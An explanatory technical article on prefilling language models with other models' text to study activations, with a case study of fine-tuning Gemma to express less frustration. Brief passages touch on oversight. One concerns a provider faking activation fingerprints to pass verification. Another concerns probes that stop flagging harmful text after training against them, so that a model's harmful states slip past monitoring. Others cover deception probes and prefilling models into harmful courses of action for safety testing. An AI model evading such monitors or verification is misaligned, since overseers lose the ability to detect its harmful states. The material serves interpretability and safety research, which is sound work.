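# Prefilling a language model with another model's text to study its internal states: what the method can and cannot show

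## How prefilling works and what is read from a model's activations

Prefilling means placing text in a language model's response before the model generates anything, so that it continues as if it had written the text itself. Programmers do this to control the format of a reply. Researchers also prefill text from another model, a person or an edited transcript. They then record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes the text, or let it continue and study what it writes.

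A researcher can use prefilling to study how one model, the reader, processes text from another, the writer. Suppose the reader is Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the writer is Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, both of which anyone can download. The researcher asks Qwen "How do vaccines work?" and keeps the first half of its answer. The researcher then sets up a conversation in which a user asks Llama the same question and Llama's reply already begins with Qwen's half-answer. Finally, the researcher runs Llama over the whole sequence and records its internal values at each word. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a larger version of this experiment that used whole answers. Five models answered the same 20 questions, including the one about vaccines, and each model then processed all the answers, including its own. This let the researchers compare each model's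 predictions on its own text with its predictions on other models' text.

### Tokens and the answer slot

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software samples a token, which means picking one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities used for sampling. At temperature 1 they are the model's own, lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one.

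Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of mostly human writing. This produces a base model, which can continue any document. Post-training then teaches it to reply as an assistant, producing the chat or "instruct" models that most people use. *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's widely used software for running models, explains that both kinds of model work by continuing a sequence of tokens.

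A conversation also reaches the model as one long sequence, formatted according to a chat template. Control tokens mark where each user and assistant message begins and ends, and where the system prompt (standing instructions about how the model should act) appears, if there is one. Templates differ between models, even between two tuned from the same base, and the wrong control tokens can make a model perform drastically worse.

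The answer slot is the part of the sequence after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Ordinarily, the input ends at that marker, and the first token the model samples begins its reply. To prefill, the software adds text to the answer slot and leaves out the marker that closes the turn, so the model continues the same turn. This works because the model receives the tokens it has already sampled as input in the same way as tokens that somebody pasted in.

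### Layers, activations and the cache

A language model passes each token through a stack of processing steps, called layers, before predicting the next token. Each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the activation at that layer and position. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model, has 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. A 300-token answer therefore produces 14,400 activations, or about 74 million numbers, and a researcher has to decide which of them to look at.

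In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the activation at the last word of a sentence can carry a good deal about the whole sentence. For attention, each layer also computes a key vector and a value vector for each token. The key helps determine how much weight later tokens give that position, and the value contains the information they receive from it. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the keys and values of past tokens never change as the text grows, and software stores them in a cache instead of recomputing them.

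When Llama processes Qwen's half-answer, it caches its own keys and values for Qwen's words. It receives only Qwen's text, not any of Qwen's internal computation. The cache also has no label for where a token came from, so if Llama had sampled the same tokens after the same question, the stored numbers would be the same, apart from rounding.

### From the writer's text to the reader's activations

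The researcher first samples answers from the writer model, then cuts them at a point that depends on the research question. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied expressions of distress using 20 highly frustrated responses from Google's Gemma 27B. They cut all of the responses at the first emotional expression, and some also at 20 tokens into the turn, where the text was still neutral. They also had another model, Claude Sonnet, paraphrase the fragments at the same emotional level, so that the reader models would not be continuing Gemma's particular style.

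Next, the researcher strips out the writer's control tokens, splits the plain text into the reader's tokens (vocabularies differ between families) and inserts it in the open assistant turn of the reader's template. If the reader is a model that reasons at length before answering, putting the text in the visible answer closes the reasoning block, so the model can no longer think before it continues, whereas putting it in the reasoning leaves the block open. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used both placements, with about the first 25 words of an answer in the visible case. In a third setup, they invented a complete earlier reply and let the conversation continue from there. Small errors matter at this stage. Wang and colleagues found that their evaluation software had added hidden tags to some of the messages it reloaded, which were visible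 only in the raw requests.

The researcher then runs the reader over the assembled sequence. Generating a 300-token answer ordinarily takes 300 successive runs of the model, but a fixed text needs only one. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes joining the question to an answer chosen in advance and getting the predictions for all the answer's tokens at once. This is replay, which many papers call teacher forcing. The reader still computes a prediction at every position, but the next token always comes from the text, even if the reader gave it a low probability.

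Replay can isolate a prompt's effect on a model's activations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generate a response under a neutral system prompt, then replayed that response behind two other prompts. One presented the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Nadaf then subtracted one set of activations from the other. Since the response tokens were identical, the difference could come only from the prompts.

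Which activations to keep is a matter of judgement, and practice varies:

- Asvin G. and Lindsey worked mainly at layer 21 of Llama's 80.
- Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, took the middle layer, at the last token of the response's content.
- Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a layer about two-thirds of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

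Some researchers average activations over all the tokens of an answer, which captures information that no single position retains but hides where in the text it arose. Raw numbers from different papers are therefore seldom comparable.

As an optional last step, the researcher lets the reader continue from the end of the prefill and examines the new text. Because sampling is random, one continuation is weak evidence, so Soligo and colleagues drew 50 for each prefill from each model and scored only the part the reader had added. Continuations need much less access than activations. Anyone can prefill a model through a company's paid interface if the company allows it, but some do not. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, models without prefill support return an error. Recording activations requires the model's weights, which is why so much of this research uses Llama, Qwen and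 Gemma.

### On-policy text, surprise and entropy

A model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Text is on-policy for a model if the model sampled it in the same context in which the researcher measures the model's activations. All other text is off-policy, including another model's answer, a person's answer, an edited answer, and the model's own words moved to a different context. For example, the responses Nadaf replayed were off-policy under the reckless and cautious prompts, even though the same model had generated them. Some cases fall in between. Hollinsworth and colleagues prompted a model to write its own truthful and deceptive answers, then kept those that a judge model verified. They note that such data are not strictly on-policy because of the prompting and the selection.

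Two quantities describe how a text sits with the reader's predictions. Surprise concerns the token that actually came next:

S = −log P(token)

Entropy concerns the whole prediction, before anyone knows which token follows:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, both come out in units called nats. Suppose that the text so far is "Vaccines work by" and that the reader's vocabulary has only three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

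| Next token | Probability p | Surprise −log p | p × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| training | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| introducing | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| teaching | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 |

The last column adds up to the entropy, 0.80 nats. If the reader had given all three tokens equal probability, the entropy would be 1.10, the maximum for three options. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it would be 0.11. Low entropy means a confident prediction, whether or not it is correct.

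If the reader samples its own next token at temperature 1, its average surprise equals its entropy. In the table's example, it picks "training" 70% of the time, with a surprise of 0.36 nats, "introducing" 20% of the time, with a surprise of 1.61, and so on. The two quantities can differ when another model writes the text. If the writer prefers "teaching" and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in the order of the table, the reader's average surprise rises to 1.97 nats, while its entropy is still 0.80. Asvin G. and Lindsey call this gap excess surprise. Off-policy text does not always raise surprise above entropy. If the writer chose "training" every time, the reader's surprise would be only 0.36 nats, which is below its entropy.

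### Probes and steering

Researchers compute surprise and entropy from the reading model's predictions. To look for something like deception or distress in its activations, they need a probe, which is a small classifier or a direction in activation space that turns an activation into a score without changing the model.

The commonest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. The researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs the model over both sets, and averages the activations within each. The direction is the difference,

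d = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average with the property and μ₋ the average without it. *Selective Steering* (2026) then divides d by its length, so that only the direction remains. With activations of two numbers instead of thousands, the arithmetic is short. If μ₊ is (4, 1) and μ₋ is (1, 5), the difference is (3, −4), its length is 5, and the direction is (0.6, −0.8).

To score a new activation, the researcher projects it onto the direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. An activation of (3, 2) scores 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2. The two averages score 1.6 and −3.4, so their midpoint scores −0.9. The new activation scores above the midpoint, which puts it on the side of the texts with the property. A common variant divides the score by the length of the activation, which gives the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations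 Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses this variant for its emotion probes.

A direction built like this captures every consistent difference between the two sets of texts, including those the researcher never intended. Sofroniew and colleagues built directions for 171 emotions. For each emotion, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, averaged the activations from the 50th token on, and subtracted the average across emotions. Because factors unrelated to emotion still affected some of the scores, they also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral conversations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, designed their data to limit such differences. They put the same factual statement in the model's answer slot after an honest and after a dishonest system prompt, and trained a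 classifier to distinguish the two cases. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the classifier could not learn from whether the statement was true.

A good probe shows that a property can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it to choose its words. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. In the notation of *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering replaces x with x + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength.

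### Why researchers prefill

Prefilling is useful largely because it gives every model the same text. If Llama and Qwen each write their own answer to a question, their activations may differ both because the models process text differently and because the answers are different. Using a shared text removes the second cause. It also lets researchers compare the models' predictions token by token. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) feeds one model's responses into both of the models being compared and looks for the positions where their predictions diverge most, relative to how uncertain each model is.

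Prefilling can also put a model in states that ordinary sampling seldom produces. Safety researchers want to know what a model does in the middle of a seriously harmful course of action, but Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to get a model to produce such transcripts by itself. With a borrowed transcript, researchers can start the model at that point. Similarly, Soligo and colleagues took some of the most frustrated responses they had, removed the last 200 tokens, and let models continue from there.

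Researchers often have little choice but to use prefills with base models. These models have not been trained on chat-formatted prompts, so they may not answer a question. If given the opening of a reply, however, a base model will continue it, and the researcher can compare the continuation with one from the chat model built on that base model. Soligo and colleagues used prefills for this reason when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo (a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI).

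## What borrowed text can show in principle

### Replay reproduces the activations

All of these uses rest on one property of language models. A model's activations depend only on its weights and on the tokens it has received so far. Write x for the prompt, y₁ … y_t for the answer's tokens up to position t, and h_t for the activation at that position. Then

h_t = F_A(x, y₁, …, y_t)

where F_A is the computation that model A's weights define. The formula has no term for who chose the tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of how to reconstruct text from activations, relies on the same fact: one run over a finished text gives a well-defined activation at every position. If A writes an answer and a researcher later replays it after the same prompt, the second run gives the activations that A had while writing, apart from rounding.

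In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) apply this to help customers check that a company selling access to a model really runs that model. The company records a compressed fingerprint of the activations while it generates an answer. The customer then runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and answer and compares the results. Generating text and processing finished text involve the same mathematical operations, so an honest company's fingerprints should match the customer's closely. But a dishonest company could write any text it liked, run the right model over it and submit the resulting fingerprint. A match therefore shows that the model could have been in this state on this text, but not that it sampled the text.

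If Llama had itself sampled the exact words of a prefill written by Qwen, no probe could tell the two cases apart. Authorship is detectable in practice because different models choose different words. Llama also computes a probability for each word before receiving it, so its later activations can carry information about how unlikely the words were. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models react to such differences, but those reactions still depend only on the weights and the tokens.

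In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard models two different token sequences almost never give the same activation at the last position. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no matches. In principle, then, one activation identifies all the text up to that point. A probe for authorship can use every detail of the wording, but it has no other information about the text's origin.

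Rounding is a small complication. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this happens when graphics processors add many numbers in parallel. During generation, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero on a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs. Replay avoids this divergence because the text is fixed.

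The remaining differences are usually small, with some exceptions. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the log-probabilities that two programs compute for the same tokens with the same weights. The average difference was small, but for a few tokens the difference came close to 1 nat. The mismatch vanished when both programs ran the same code and added numbers in a fixed order. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found differences consistent with rounding in an ordinary model, but many more large ones in a mixture-of-experts model. Such models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a small numerical difference can change which ones. A sensible precaution is to replay some of the reader's own text first and measure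 how far the reader's activations move, since a difference smaller than that is not evidence of an effect of authorship.

### When the replay leaves something out

The identity requires the second run to receive everything that the first one did. Saved transcripts often lack part of it.

Researchers often omit the system prompt when they save a model's text. For example, a researcher may tell a model to act as a pirate, then save only the question and the answer. Processing the same words without the instruction changes their activations because the context is different. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama generate text under eight personas and then process it under each of them. Its predictions were most confident when the generating and processing personas matched.

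Reasoning matters in the same way. A model may write a thousand tokens of reasoning before a one-line answer. If the software keeps only the answer, the answer's tokens can no longer attend to the keys and values of the reasoning. "The result is 42" then comes right after the question, and the model may give 42 a low probability even though the missing reasoning had made it almost certain.

Formatting and tokenisation can differ even when a transcript looks complete. In Qwen's vocabulary, "The" is one token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too, so a model can occasionally sample the word in two pieces. Software that saves only the text and splits it again later will produce the single token. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, decoded and re-encoded answers from four models. In the worst case this changed 5.2% of the answers, but never more than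 0.08% of the tokens. The problem is rare, though one changed token can affect the activations at every later position. Saving the original token numbers avoids it. If the writer and reader have different vocabularies, the reader can't use the writer's token numbers, and the researcher has to accept the reader's standard way of splitting the text. An extra line break or a different chat template has similar effects.

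Steering is the least visible case, because the transcript contains the words the model wrote while steered but not the added vector. Replaying the transcript without that vector measures the unsteered model on the steered model's text. Transcripts also omit edits to the cache. In one experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey overwrote the stored keys and values for the user's question but left its tokens unchanged, and this changed the model's verdict on whether its answer began with a prefill.

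In each case, researchers can fix the problem by restoring the missing instruction, reasoning, token numbers or vector. If a company hides a model's reasoning, they can't restore it, and the replay then examines the model in a different context from the one in which it wrote the answer.

### The average wanted and the average measured

Most research questions concern what a model is typically like, so they call for an average over many texts. Let f_A(x, y) be any number computed from A's activations on answer y to prompt x, such as the average score of a distress probe. To find out what A's activations are like when it answers by itself, a researcher needs the average over answers that A writes:

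wanted: E_{y∼A}[f_A(x, y)] = Σ_y p_A(y | x) f_A(x, y)

Here p_A(y | x) is the probability that A gives answer y. With text from another writer, B, the average becomes

measured: E_{y∼B}[f_A(x, y)] = Σ_y p_B(y | x) f_A(x, y)

The function f_A is the same in both lines, because A does the reading in both. Only the share of each text in the average differs. Suppose that there are just two possible answers, with these invented numbers:

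| Answer | Probability that A writes it | Probability that B writes it | A's distress score on it | Weight p_A / p_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Upset | 0.1 | 0.6 | 7 | 0.17 |

The wanted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, while the measured average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 4.6. The scores of 1 and 7 are both correct readings of A's activations, but the measured average is almost three times the wanted average because B writes the upset answer six times as often as A does.

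The mismatch is sometimes deliberate. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, wanted a probe that predicts whether a conversation is heading towards bad behaviour. A well-behaved model produces few examples, so they took transcripts from tests of a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, and ran them through the model they wanted to test. They trained the probe on the resulting activations, but it then had to score conversations containing the tested model's own replies. Training on Gemma's replies doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on these conversations, so it needs to be tested on them.

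There is an exact way to get from the measured average to the wanted one. Multiply each of B's texts by the ratio of its two probabilities before averaging:

E_{y∼A}[f_A(x, y)] = E_{y∼B}[w(y) f_A(x, y)], with w(y) = p_A(y | x) / p_B(y | x)

In the example, 0.4 × 2.25 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1667 × 7 gives 1.6 again. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes it for language models and states its condition on support, the set of texts a writer can produce. B must give some probability to every text that A might write and that contributes to the average. If B never wrote the calm answer, no weighting of B's texts could include that answer in the average.

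Ordinary practice often breaks this condition. At temperature zero, B produces a single answer to each prompt and gives every other answer a probability of zero. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which rules out any answer that contains one of them. A passage that a person wrote or edited has no known p_B. If A and B use different vocabularies, the probability of a text under either model is a sum over all the ways of splitting it into that model's tokens. Researchers seldom compute this sum in full.

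When the condition holds and the weights stay moderate, borrowed text can even give a better estimate of the average than A's own text. Re and colleagues show that the best possible writer would produce each text with probability proportional to p_A × |f_A|, so texts that contribute a lot to the average would make up more of its samples. If A shows some behaviour once in a million answers, using text from a writer that shows it often could greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

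### Why reweighting fails on long texts

The weight of a text is a product with one factor per token:

w(y) = Π_t p_A(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) / p_B(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

The logarithms of these factors add up. For each token, the log ratio equals B's surprise minus A's surprise. It is usually negative on text from B, because B tends to give its own words a higher probability than A does. If the log ratio averages −0.1 per token, a modest disagreement, a typical weight is e⁻¹, or 0.37, after 10 tokens and e⁻⁵, or 0.007, after 50. After 200 tokens, the length of a short answer, it is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

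Yet the weights of all the texts that B might write must average exactly 1. Very rare texts with enormous weights bring the average up to 1, and a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly contain none of them, so the estimate is useless even though the formula is correct. Larger disagreements between the models shrink typical weights faster. In the earlier example, where the writer preferred "teaching" and the reader "training", the log ratio averages −1.17, so a typical weight falls to about e⁻²⁰ after only seventeen such tokens. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training models with off-policy text, also points out that variance grows exponentially with the length of the text.

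Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of texts needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Here, D is the average of log w over texts that A writes. If D averages 0.1 per token, 200-token answers require about e²⁰, or 485 million, samples from B. The theorem applies to any pair of distributions. For example, the main term of the formula gives about 14 million sets of 200 fair-coin tosses for learning about 200 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

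Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that smaller samples are insufficient by using a function equal to 1 for every text. Its weighted average over such a sample is likely to fall well below 1. A researcher who reweights borrowed text can therefore check the sample by averaging the weights alone. If the result is far below 1, the sample has missed the texts that matter. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes them add up to 1, but this does not fix a sample that is too small, because they prove essentially the same threshold for that version. The answer then depends on the one or two texts that happened to get the largest weights.

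For rare behaviours the threshold is slightly different. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the result for this case, where D compares the writer only with A's answers that contain the behaviour. A writer that resembles A in general may still be a poor choice if its harmful answers are unlike A's.

Yu and colleagues partly correct for small differences between two programs that run the same weights by reweighting each token by its own ratio. This corrects the prediction at each position but leaves the preceding text as the first program wrote it, and with a prefill, the preceding text is the main concern. Even with these small differences, the bound on the squared error for one trained model was more than twenty times as large with exact correction as without it, so they cap the largest ratios and accept some bias.

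The ratio also measures how strongly a text indicates which model wrote it. A log ratio of −20 means that B is about 485 million times as likely as A to produce the text. When a text is so clearly B's, no practical reweighting can turn it into a sample of A's own. If A's weights are available, it is much easier to let A write some answers and measure those.

### Reader effects and writer effects

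Fine-tuning changes how a model processes text and also which text it writes. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model to express less distress, and that a researcher then measures distress with a probe. These scores are invented:

| | Original model's text | Fine-tuned model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model reads | 8 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model reads | 6 | 2 |

When each model reads its own text, the two score 8 and 2, a drop of 6. How much of that drop comes from changing the reader, and how much from changing the writer?

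One route changes the reader first. Replacing the original reader with the fine-tuned one lowers the score on the original text from 8 to 6, a reader effect of 2. Changing the text then lowers it from 6 to 2, a writer effect of 4. The other route changes the text first, which lowers the score from 8 to 3, a writer effect of 5. Changing the reader then lowers it from 3 to 2, a reader effect of 1. The total drop of 6 therefore splits into reader and writer effects as either 2 + 4 or 1 + 5. The splits differ because fine-tuning lowers the score by 2 on the original text and by 1 on the other. Both are correct, and no further measurement can determine which order is right. A researcher could report the midpoint, 1.5 + 4.5, but only as a convention.

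Researchers in medicine and social science know this problem from causal mediation analysis, which separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's natural direct effect is the change it would cause if each patient took the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Its natural indirect effect is the change that would occur if patients did not take the drug but each took the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it.

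In the example, fine-tuning corresponds to the drug, the text to the aspirin and the probe score to the outcome. The direct effect lowers the score by 2, from 8 to 6, and the indirect effect lowers it by 5, from 8 to 3. These drops add up to 7, which is more than the total drop of 6. Pearl proves that natural effects add up to the total in general only if one of them is measured in reverse, starting from the treated state. Here, switching from the fine-tuned model's text back to the original text, with the fine-tuned model still reading, raises the score from 2 to 6. Subtracting this rise of 4 from the direct effect of −2 gives the total effect of −6. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), James Robins and Sander Greenland had earlier named the two parts of such a split the pure direct effect (here 2) and the total indirect effect (here 4).

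With patients, the off-diagonal cells of the table are very hard to fill. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes that they depend on outcomes nobody observes, so the data alone cannot determine the direct and indirect effects. Pearl explains that a researcher would have to test the same people with and without the drug, which is rarely possible. With language models, anyone who has both sets of weights can fill all four cells by replay, so the comparison of readers is a controlled experiment.

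Comparing the models only on the original text can miss some or all of the effect of fine-tuning. A study that did so would find a drop of 2 here, a third of the change between the models' scores on their own answers. One study of Gemma before and after fine-tuning compared the models on shared text in this way. If both models had scored 8 on the original text and 2 on the new text, such a study would have found no effect, even though the fine-tuned model's score on its own answers was 6 lower than the original model's score on its own.

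### Three claims to keep apart

Measurements on borrowed text can support three different claims about a model A:

| Claim | Quantity | Text required |
|---|---|---|
| How A represents a given text | f_A(x, y) | That text, from any writer |
| How A differs from model B on that text | f_A(x, y) − f_B(x, y) | The same text, which both models process |
| What state A is in when it acts by itself | Average of f_A(x, y) over y from A | Text that A samples in that context |

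Replay shows how A represents a text, because A produces the activations regardless of who wrote the text. It may still be unclear whether a high probe score means distress, but that would also be unclear if A had written the text.

A comparison between models also requires scores on a common scale. A fine-tuned model usually keeps much of the original's structure, so one probe may work for both, although fine-tuning can shift the direction the probe relies on. Llama and Qwen have unrelated activations and need separate probes, and a score of 6 on one probe does not mean the same as a 6 on the other. Surprise and entropy are easier to compare across models because both are measured in nats, at least where the two vocabularies split the text in the same way. Even a sound comparison holds only for the kind of text tested, as the reader effects of 2 and 1 in the example illustrate.

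A prefill shows what state A would be in, and with what probabilities it would continue, if it ever wrote this text after this prompt. This result is exact, because the activations would be the same, but it doesn't show how often A would write the text on its own. A model could get a distress score of 8 on a borrowed outburst whether it writes such outbursts every day or never. Asvin G. and Lindsey warn that a model's behaviour after a prefill is not the same as its natural behaviour, which complicates the use of prefills in evaluations. The result can still be useful for safety testing, because anyone who can prefill a model can put it in that position on purpose.

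## Two models read the same text: comparisons before and after fine-tuning

The versions of a model before and after fine-tuning are convenient to compare, because the same measure can often be applied to both. Researchers have compared such pairs on the original model's answers, on random web text, and on user prompts that neither version had answered yet.

### Training Gemma to stay calm

Gemma 27B often produces frustrated replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Soligo and colleagues gave nine models impossible number puzzles, simple questions and ordinary user requests, and told them that every answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the most negative passage in each reply from 0 to 10. Across the tests, an average of 35% of Gemma 27B's replies scored 5 or more, which the researchers call high frustration. For models from developers other than Google, the figure was below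 1%.

To reduce this, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Gemma wrote all the answers. To get calm ones, the researchers added reassuring sentences to the prompts, kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1, and deleted the reassurance. They paired 280 replies that had scored 3 or more with calm replies to the same puzzles. The contrast was often slight. Two-thirds of the rejected replies scored exactly 3, and one preferred reply, which the judge had scored 0, included the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

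For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_calm − Δ_upset))

where Δ is the log-probability of an answer under the model in training minus its log-probability under the original model, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β was 0.1. At the start both Δs are zero, so the loss is 0.69. If the calm answer gains 10 nats relative to the upset one, the loss falls to 0.31. Training adjusted only adapters, which are small matrices added to a model's frozen weights (a technique called LoRA). With eight pairs per step, it took 35 steps.

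High-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. Frustration also fell on factual questions and everyday requests, although all the training pairs were number puzzles. Scores on tests of maths, science and emotional understanding did not fall. Training Gemma only to imitate calm replies did not work. One version of that training made its replies slightly more distressed, perhaps because they became much longer and left more room for emotional language.

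These percentages come from conversations in which each model wrote its own replies. In a long conversation, a model processes its earlier replies again, and this can amplify a small change. When Soligo and colleagues replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a placeholder, about 14% of its replies to impossible puzzles showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when it had the full history. Slightly calmer first replies could prevent many of the later high-frustration ones, so the fall to 0.3% doesn't require an equally large change in how Gemma processes a given text.

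### Emotion scores on the original model's outbursts

To measure internal changes, the researchers replayed through both models frustrated conversations that the original Gemma had written. The replies were therefore on-policy for the original model but off-policy for the fine-tuned one.

Soligo and colleagues measured emotion in Gemma's activations without training a probe. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers can apply the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to see which words already score highly there. Soligo and colleagues searched Gemma's vocabulary for words that describe anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear or sadness, and found 1,200 emotion tokens. They expressed each token's logit in standard deviations from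 its average on 500 samples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, then averaged these values over the tokens for each emotion to get that emotion's score. Since all logits tended to rise and fall together during a conversation, they also removed the part of each score that random tokens shared.

They plotted anger and sadness scores across one 12,000-token conversation about an impossible puzzle, averaging over layers 30 to 40 of Gemma's 62. By the end of the first turn, the original model's anger score was 0.6 standard deviations above its usual level. Sadness replaced anger towards the end, where the reply degenerated into repeated sad-face emojis. In the fine-tuned model, neither score rose above 0.2 on the same tokens.

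A second analysis compared the scores by layer in 12 highly frustrated conversations. It looked at the period 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional expression, the 20 tokens just before it, and the last 20 tokens of the conversation. In the original model, scores for every emotion except joy were above their usual level, especially in the middle layers, and they were already raised before the first emotional words. The scores peaked at about 1.5 in the original model and 0.5 in the fine-tuned one.

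Soligo and colleagues also tested which layers the training needs to change. They repeated it with adapters on only some layers and ran a smaller set of evaluations:

| Layers with adapters | Effect on expressed frustration |
|---|---|
| Last 20 | Too weak |
| Last 30 | Close to training all layers |
| 25–30 only, or 30–35 only | Average score below 1.1 on every evaluation |
| 20–25 only, or 35–40 only | Slightly less effective |
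| Groups between 40 and 50 | Little effect |

If DPO had only filtered Gemma's choice of words at the end of its computation, adapters on the last 20 layers should have been enough. Soligo and colleagues conclude in the paper that DPO suppressed internal as well as expressed negative emotions. In a shorter summary, they more cautiously call the results "consistent with" a change to internal states.

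### Other explanations for the lower scores

The fine-tuned model's scores could be lower because it responds more calmly to the same text, because the text has become improbable for it, or because training moved its activations away from the directions used to compute the scores.

DPO makes upset answers less likely relative to calm ones, so the fine-tuned model probably had higher surprise on the outbursts than the model that wrote them. How much higher is hard to guess, because a relative change of 10 nats is only 0.01 nats per token if it is spread over a 1,000-token answer, but 2 nats per token if it falls on five emotional words. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers, so the calm one may have become more likely without the upset one becoming less so. Soligo and colleagues did not report surprise, but the original model's scores had already risen before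 the first emotional words, while the fine-tuned model's stayed flatter. Improbable wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although it may have widened the gap later in the conversations.

A more serious problem is that the measure records how strongly an activation favours emotion words, and DPO had trained Gemma to write fewer of them. A model that remained in a distress-like state but no longer expressed it in words could also get a low score. The researchers used logits to avoid generating training data for probes. They acknowledge that hidden emotions may be hard to detect, because a measure can be checked only against the sentiment of the text.

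The measure could also have become less accurate after training. The adapters did not change the output matrix, so the researchers could use the same one to score both models, but the middle-layer activations may have moved relative to it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), for example, a fixed probe for harmful text gave lower average scores to both harmful and harmless answers during fine-tuning, until it no longer flagged the harmful ones. The two groups were still separable, so a new probe could have told them apart. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. If a retrained probe works, the information has moved, but if it fails too, the information is probably gone.

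Gemma's 35 training steps left less time for such drift. The fine-tuned model's sadness and anger scores also stayed above its joy score on the outbursts, so the measure still had some meaning. Replaying a story about a distressed person through both models would check the measure directly. If the models scored alike on the story but differently on Gemma's outbursts, the measure would still be working and the change would be specific to Gemma's own distress.

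The researchers' controls were the WildChat baseline, the correction for random tokens and the comparison with joy. They did not report scores on calm text or on distressed text from another writer. They also reported no scores on the fine-tuned model's own replies, so half of the two-by-two comparison of readers and writers is missing.

The adapter experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because the layers that training must change may not be the ones that represent the emotion. For comparison, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models before and after post-training whether German texts were by a person or an AI. Laubrock measured accuracy with d′, the distance between the two groups' scores in standard deviations, where zero is chance. Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, scored 0.43 before post-training. Replacing its first eight layers with those of the fine-tuned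 version lowered its score to −0.50, so changing the early layers was enough to remove the ability.

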